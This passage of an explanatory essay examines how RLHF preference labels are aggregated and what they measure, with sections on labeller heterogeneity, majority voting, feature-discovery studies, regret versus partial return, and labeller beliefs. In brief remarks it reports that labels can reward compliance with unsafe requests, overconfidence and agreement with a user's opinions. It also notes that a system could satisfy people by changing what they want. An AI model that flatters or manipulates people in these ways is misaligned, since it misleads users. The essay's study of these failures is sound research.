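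In a simulation with two opposite personalities and a third type, the researchers trained a separate model for each type they inferred. For the two opposite personalities, accuracy was 51.5% and 55.0% with choices between two options, and 58.4% for both with choices among three. Models trained with the true types reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so adding a third option improved accuracy but left most of the gap between inferred and true types.

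Rankings of three responses are not always enough to tell different mixes of people apart if each response can have any score for each type of person. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), which studies the extension of the Bradley–Terry model to full rankings, proves that with k types of people and rankings of m responses, some mixes are impossible to tell apart whenever m is at most 2k − 1. Two types can therefore require rankings of four responses, and three types can require rankings of six. *MoPLEx* (2026) builds on this proof.

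These failures may be rare. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) proves that, with at least four responses, two types can be recovered for almost all possible scores. But the proof assumes there are only two types, which a developer would have to justify.

Rankings like those of Ouyang and colleagues' labellers contain some of this information, but splitting them into pairs and storing the pairs without the labeller's identity discards it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who gave each label, no training method that minimises an average loss can reliably estimate how much people vary in the strength of their preferences.

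### In defence of majorities

Developers might reasonably settle for a reward model that follows the majority. Standard training doesn't guarantee this, because it ranks responses by Borda count, which can place a response above one that most people prefer to it. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the conflict disappears if exactly one person compares each pair of responses to a prompt. Each response's Borda count is then its number of wins, so a response that beats every other gets the highest score. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it.

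Xiao and colleagues offer this to explain why RLHF works in practice, since a second label on each pair would double the cost. However, with one label per pair, the majority in their theorem is just one person's choice. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to each of two alternatives. If a different person judges each pair, A wins both comparisons only 36% of the time. With nine alternatives, it wins them all 1% of the time. The theorem shows that the scores are consistent with the labels in the dataset, but those labels may differ greatly from what most people prefer. A neural network also pools labels from similar pairs, so it can learn the overall vote shares that cause the conflict.

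When several people judge each pair, the researchers recommend replacing their labels with a single majority label. Training then ranks responses by how many alternatives they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the earlier example, standard training ranked C above B even though a majority preferred B. Majority labels give A two wins, B one and C none, so the resulting ranking agrees with the majority on every pair.

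Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove in *The Sign Estimator* that the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility if people's tastes vary symmetrically around the average. This means that for every person who likes a response more than average, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. They propose training a reward model to match which response the majority chose instead of the size of the majority. In simulations with AI models of real survey respondents, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, even though the simulations did not impose the symmetry condition.

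Symmetry is plausible for preferences about length, where some people want more detail and others want less. It fails in the Pell Grant example, where most customers lose a little from reading about the grant and a few gain a lot. No majority label could show that the few should win, because it doesn't record how much people care or how large the majority was, so a 55–45 vote and a 90–10 vote produce the same label.

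*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps track of the share of people who chose each response. Xiao and colleagues suggest that if three out of five people prefer A, a chatbot could give A 60% of the time and B 40%, so that it doesn't ignore the other two. This is fair if those two want something different, but if they misread the instructions, the chatbot will give B 40% of the time because of their mistake.

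## Which attribute of a response the labels track

Labellers who always picked the longer of two emails to the professor would be perfectly reliable, but their labels would measure helpfulness only as well as length does. A developer therefore needs to know which attribute the labels track, as well as how reliable they are.

Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl discussed in 1955. They were concerned with attributes such as anxiety, which have no accepted measure to check a new test against. If a test measures anxiety, for example, people should score higher before surgery than after they recover, and their scores should have little to do with their vocabulary.

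If preference labels measure helpfulness, emails asking a professor for an extension that win comparisons should also get more extensions, and labellers who have time to check the facts should mostly pick the same winners as labellers who don't. Adding bold type to a two-line answer should hardly affect whether it wins. If one of these predictions fails, the fault could lie in the labels or in the developer's theory of helpfulness, and the failure alone wouldn't show which.

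Preference datasets rarely record what happened after someone used a response, so most researchers ask which features of a response predict that people will pick it.

### Finding the features that predict a choice

Earlier studies usually chose a few features in advance, such as length or politeness, and could miss anything the researchers hadn't thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, extract the features from the data instead. They applied their method to seven preference datasets:

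1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the researchers subtract one response's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to reconstruct this difference from a few of 32 features. It uses about four features per pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference, for example as "uses emojis". Another language model applies that description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values.
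3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

The first two steps show which preferences a dataset could reveal, without using the labels. Participants in two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction, to start conversations about their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's responses differ more in content.

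These are some of the effects from the third step, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's public dataset | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic's public dataset | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
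| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Some preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's dataset. Anthropic's labellers preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, while Chatbot Arena's users voted heavily against refusals, often in favour of unsafe content. The datasets differ in people, prompts and instructions, so comparing them cannot show which of these causes the reversals. But a developer who mixes the datasets, as many do, is combining labels that track different attributes.

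The features explain a good part of the labels. Movva and colleagues measured how often a model predicts a higher chance of A winning for a pair where A won than for a pair where B won. Guessing would score 0.5. A model using the features scored 0.672 on average, and a full reward model scored 0.766. Some Community Alignment labellers also explained their choices in writing, and the method did not use these explanations. A language model judged that 60% of them matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Cronbach and Meehl wanted this kind of agreement between separate sources.

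Movva and colleagues point out that a feature can predict a choice without being the reason for it. In Community Alignment, for example, labellers tended to reject responses that discussed sustainability. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because about three-quarters of the labellers describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request, so people were probably rejecting answers that wandered off the subject. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to give lower scores to responses about sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

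Formatting is harder to judge. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's win rate by 48 points, although an estimated 18% of labellers prefer paragraphs. Bullet points may make a recipe easier to follow but a letter of condolence worse. Similarly, extra length can add useful detail or padding. A regression can show that people favour a feature, but we need evidence about what they do with the answer to tell whether the feature helps them.

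Movva and colleagues also swapped the winner and loser in 1,000 of the Chatbot Arena pairs that most strongly contrasted a refusal with an unsafe answer. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the right response on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. A model trained on the swapped labels scored 46.2%, and its other abilities did not suffer. The original model had learned its labels well enough, but many of those labels recorded whether a response complied with the request rather than whether it was good.

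### Confidence and factual errors

Labellers' dislike of uncertainty could be reasonable when the facts are clear, since "it depends" is then an unhelpful answer. But an answer that admits real uncertainty is better than one that hides it. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model may simply learn to penalise uncertainty, and they cite earlier evidence that training on Anthropic's dataset makes models overconfident. PRISM's labellers, who often discussed abortion or religion, marked down definitive opinions, so people don't favour confidence on every subject.

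The method says little about factual accuracy. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. An older study, *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), did include them. An AI model, GPT-4-Turbo, rated responses from about 5,200 Chatbot Arena pairs on 29 properties, and a regression estimated how much each property affected the vote. The table shows how often a response should win if its only advantage is having fewer errors of a given kind:

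| Fewer errors of this kind | Human voters | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49% | 50% |
| Moderate | 52% | 58% |
| Severe | 63% | 76% |

Errors barely influenced people's preferences unless they were severe. People also disliked responses that admitted their limits and, when they had stated an opinion, favoured responses that supported it. Comparing people with GPT-4-Turbo is unfair, though, because the same model had decided what counted as an error. People may still value accuracy, since somebody who asks a chatbot a question often doesn't know the answer and may not notice a mistake.

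*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) gives more encouraging evidence about whether labels track the attributes developers intend. It compares a reward model before and after training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Before training, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text, other things being equal. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, while the amount that eloquence added to the score fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. The model had evidently learned something about harm from the labels, not just about good prose. However, an AI model classified the texts as harmless or eloquent, so these results depend on the accuracy of its classifications.

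After training, the reward model still disagreed with the human label on 26% of pairs. On most of those pairs, the AI model that rated the features did not agree with the human label either. Revel and colleagues suggest that noisy labels are partly responsible. That is plausible, but the two AI systems could also tend to miss the same kind of thing, including something the labellers noticed.

### Partial return and regret

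In a simple driving game, researchers can write several formulas for the quality of a route and test which one people's choices follow. They can't do this for the helpfulness of an email, because nobody can write a formula for it.

The usual assumption, which Christiano and colleagues made for their video clips, is that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards earned during each clip. The main alternative is regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. If nothing in the game is random,

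regret = best total from the start − (rewards during the clip + best total from where the clip ends)

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for collecting a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which ends the game. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 44. A labeller watches two three-move clips. In one, the vehicle drives directly away from the goal and collects a coin. In the other, it drives straight towards the goal.

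| | Coin path | Direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards during the clip (partial return) | −2 | −3 |
| Best total from where the clip ends | 41 | 47 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

The coin path has the higher partial return, but the direct path has the lower regret. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 73% of people will pick the coin path if we use partial return, and that 99% will pick the direct path if we use regret.

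A wrong assumption about which attribute labellers compare would distort what a reward model learns, even if every labeller answered sincerely. Suppose people choose a direct path over one that collects a coin because the direct path is the better decision. A developer who assumes they are comparing partial returns would have to conclude that collecting the coin loses points.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested the two formulas on human choices. They taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game, presenting the rewards as dollars, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had understood it. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither formula came close to explaining every choice. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret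 formula typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the option a person chose, and partial return assigned it about 54%.

Partial return has another weakness that even unlimited data would not fix. If a vehicle loses a point per move, adding 2 points to the reward for every move means it gains a point instead, so it should avoid the goal and keep driving forever. But the change raises the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same. Knox and colleagues prove that regret doesn't have this problem. The change would alter which actions are best, and therefore which clips have low regret.

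The two formulas differ little for a single response to a single prompt, because nothing follows the response. They differ more in longer conversations, where a chatbot that asks a clarifying question gives the user nothing yet but may give a better answer on the next turn. In Anthropic's dataset, responses that give direct advice instead of asking such a question win 7 percentage points more often. This may be because labellers find the questions unnecessary or because they judge only what they have received so far, and the labels are consistent with either explanation.

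### Changing which quantity people report

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people follow whichever formula the developer had chosen. Participants first learned the rewards in the delivery game. Some then saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, without any instruction to use it. Others learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback. A third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other participants chose the path with "better immediate outcomes" or the one that "reflects better decision-making". The table shows how many choices matched each formula:

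| Change to the procedure | Partial return: control → changed | Regret: control → changed |
|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Train people to use it | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Train people, then test them in a different game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Change the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Showing people the numbers and training them on the same game had significant effects for both formulas. The other two changes moved people significantly only towards partial return. People already leaned towards regret, which left less room to move them further, and those who had to learn regret and then a new game found it harder to concentrate. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to promote a third formula significantly moved people towards regret instead.

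These samples are small, with about 40 people per group in the first experiment and nine or ten in the others. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment because they misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. Excluding them makes sense for testing the formulas, but it leaves open how ordinary labellers would react.

The researchers may be measuring preferences better, or they may be manufacturing the quantity they want to find. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they change how people use their values to answer without changing the values themselves. The researchers can check, because they know the rewards that participants learned. When the display showed the quantity that the learning method assumed, the labels usually led to near-optimal driving more often than ordinary labels did. This would be hard to explain if participants had merely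 become obedient and were not using the true rewards.

The training experiment taught participants a rule for comparing paths and did not ask which path they preferred. The final question asked which path had the highest "score so far", or the highest "biggest possible final score" for those who had learned regret. When asked how often they agreed that the taught rule picked the better path, participants averaged 4.2 out of 7 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. People who had learned partial return were therefore often applying a standard they only half accepted, so their answers could measure partial return accurately and still be a poor measure of which path they thought was better.

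The driving results are persuasive because the researchers assigned participants their values, in dollars, before asking anything, and so could check the answers against them. Preference labels for language models can't be checked this way. Labellers aren't told how many points politeness is worth, so if a new question changes the labels, the developer has no known answer to compare them with. The developer could instead ask different groups different questions, interpret each group's labels with the formula that matches its question, and see whether the inferred values agree. Agreement would suggest that the questions measure the same underlying values. If the inferred value of politeness changed with every question, the construction view would be more convincing.

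### What labellers believe about the system

People's choices may also depend on what they expect the AI system to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. The regret formula assumes that the car will drive perfectly after the clip ends. The paper replaces this assumption with the labeller's own expectation of how the car will drive.

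To test whether beliefs about how well a car drives affect people's preferences, an experiment had some people watch a simulated car drive well and others watch it drift across lanes and crash. Everyone then compared the same kinds of clips, in which both cars drove legally but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crashes preferred caution more. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person from the group that saw the crashes would have a more cautious average preference than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 65% of the time.

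The difference was statistically significant, with 46 people in each group, but neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. Participants also read in the instructions that their answers would help improve the car, which encouraged them to think about its abilities. The analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence. The study shows that beliefs can influence labels, but it does not show how much they do so in ordinary labelling.

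It is unclear whether developers should remove this influence. In the researchers' simulations, an agent that moved at random half the time did slightly better when the simulated labeller knew this than when the labeller assumed the agent was perfect. When only 10% of the moves were random, assuming perfection worked better. A similar problem could arise with chatbots. A labeller who thinks a chatbot often gets doses wrong might prefer that it refer patients to a pharmacist, while one who trusts it might prefer a direct answer. Even if both labellers wanted the same thing for patients, a reward model would treat their disagreement as a difference in values.

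### Are preferences the right target?

Even labels that measured preferences perfectly might not show how an AI system should behave. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A preference records only that one option came out ahead. Two labellers may prefer the same email, one because it is honest and the other because it is likely to work. When they later have to choose between an honest email and a more effective one, they will disagree, and no one could have predicted this from their earlier labels.

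Using a single score also assumes that people can always trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally good. If they have to pick one, the label will record a preference they don't have.

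I think their strongest point is that a preference can be perfectly consistent and still be a bad guide to conduct. Some people want to harm others, and some have adapted their wishes to oppressive or addictive circumstances. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system could satisfy people's expressed preferences by changing what they want, and measuring satisfaction alone would not reveal this. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* notes that RLHF also does not separate deep moral commitments from superficial tastes.

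Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their criticism of the view that preferences adequately represent human values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that labellers are usually not reporting what they want overall. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers, for example, judged how well a response followed an instruction, which is a judgement about whether the response is good of its kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work for such judgements in narrow tasks, like planning a trip or solving homework problems, where people are usually willing to weigh time against comfort or correctness against brevity. They object to extending these scores to a general assistant that acts across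 many parts of someone's life.

A defender of comparisons can also use them to apply the negotiated standards. A student who shows a chatbot a weak essay may prefer a reply full of praise and still recognise that a good tutor would point out the missing argument. A developer could ask labellers both "Which reply would you rather receive?" and "Which reply would a good tutor give?" If the answers differ, the second question is closer to the target that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, and it still compares two responses.

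This reply defends the use of comparisons, but not the assumption that whatever people pick is the right target. Someone still has to decide what a good tutor should do for a student, and labellers who disagree about that will disagree about the essay. More comparisons would show how many people hold each view of tutoring, but not which view the chatbot should follow.
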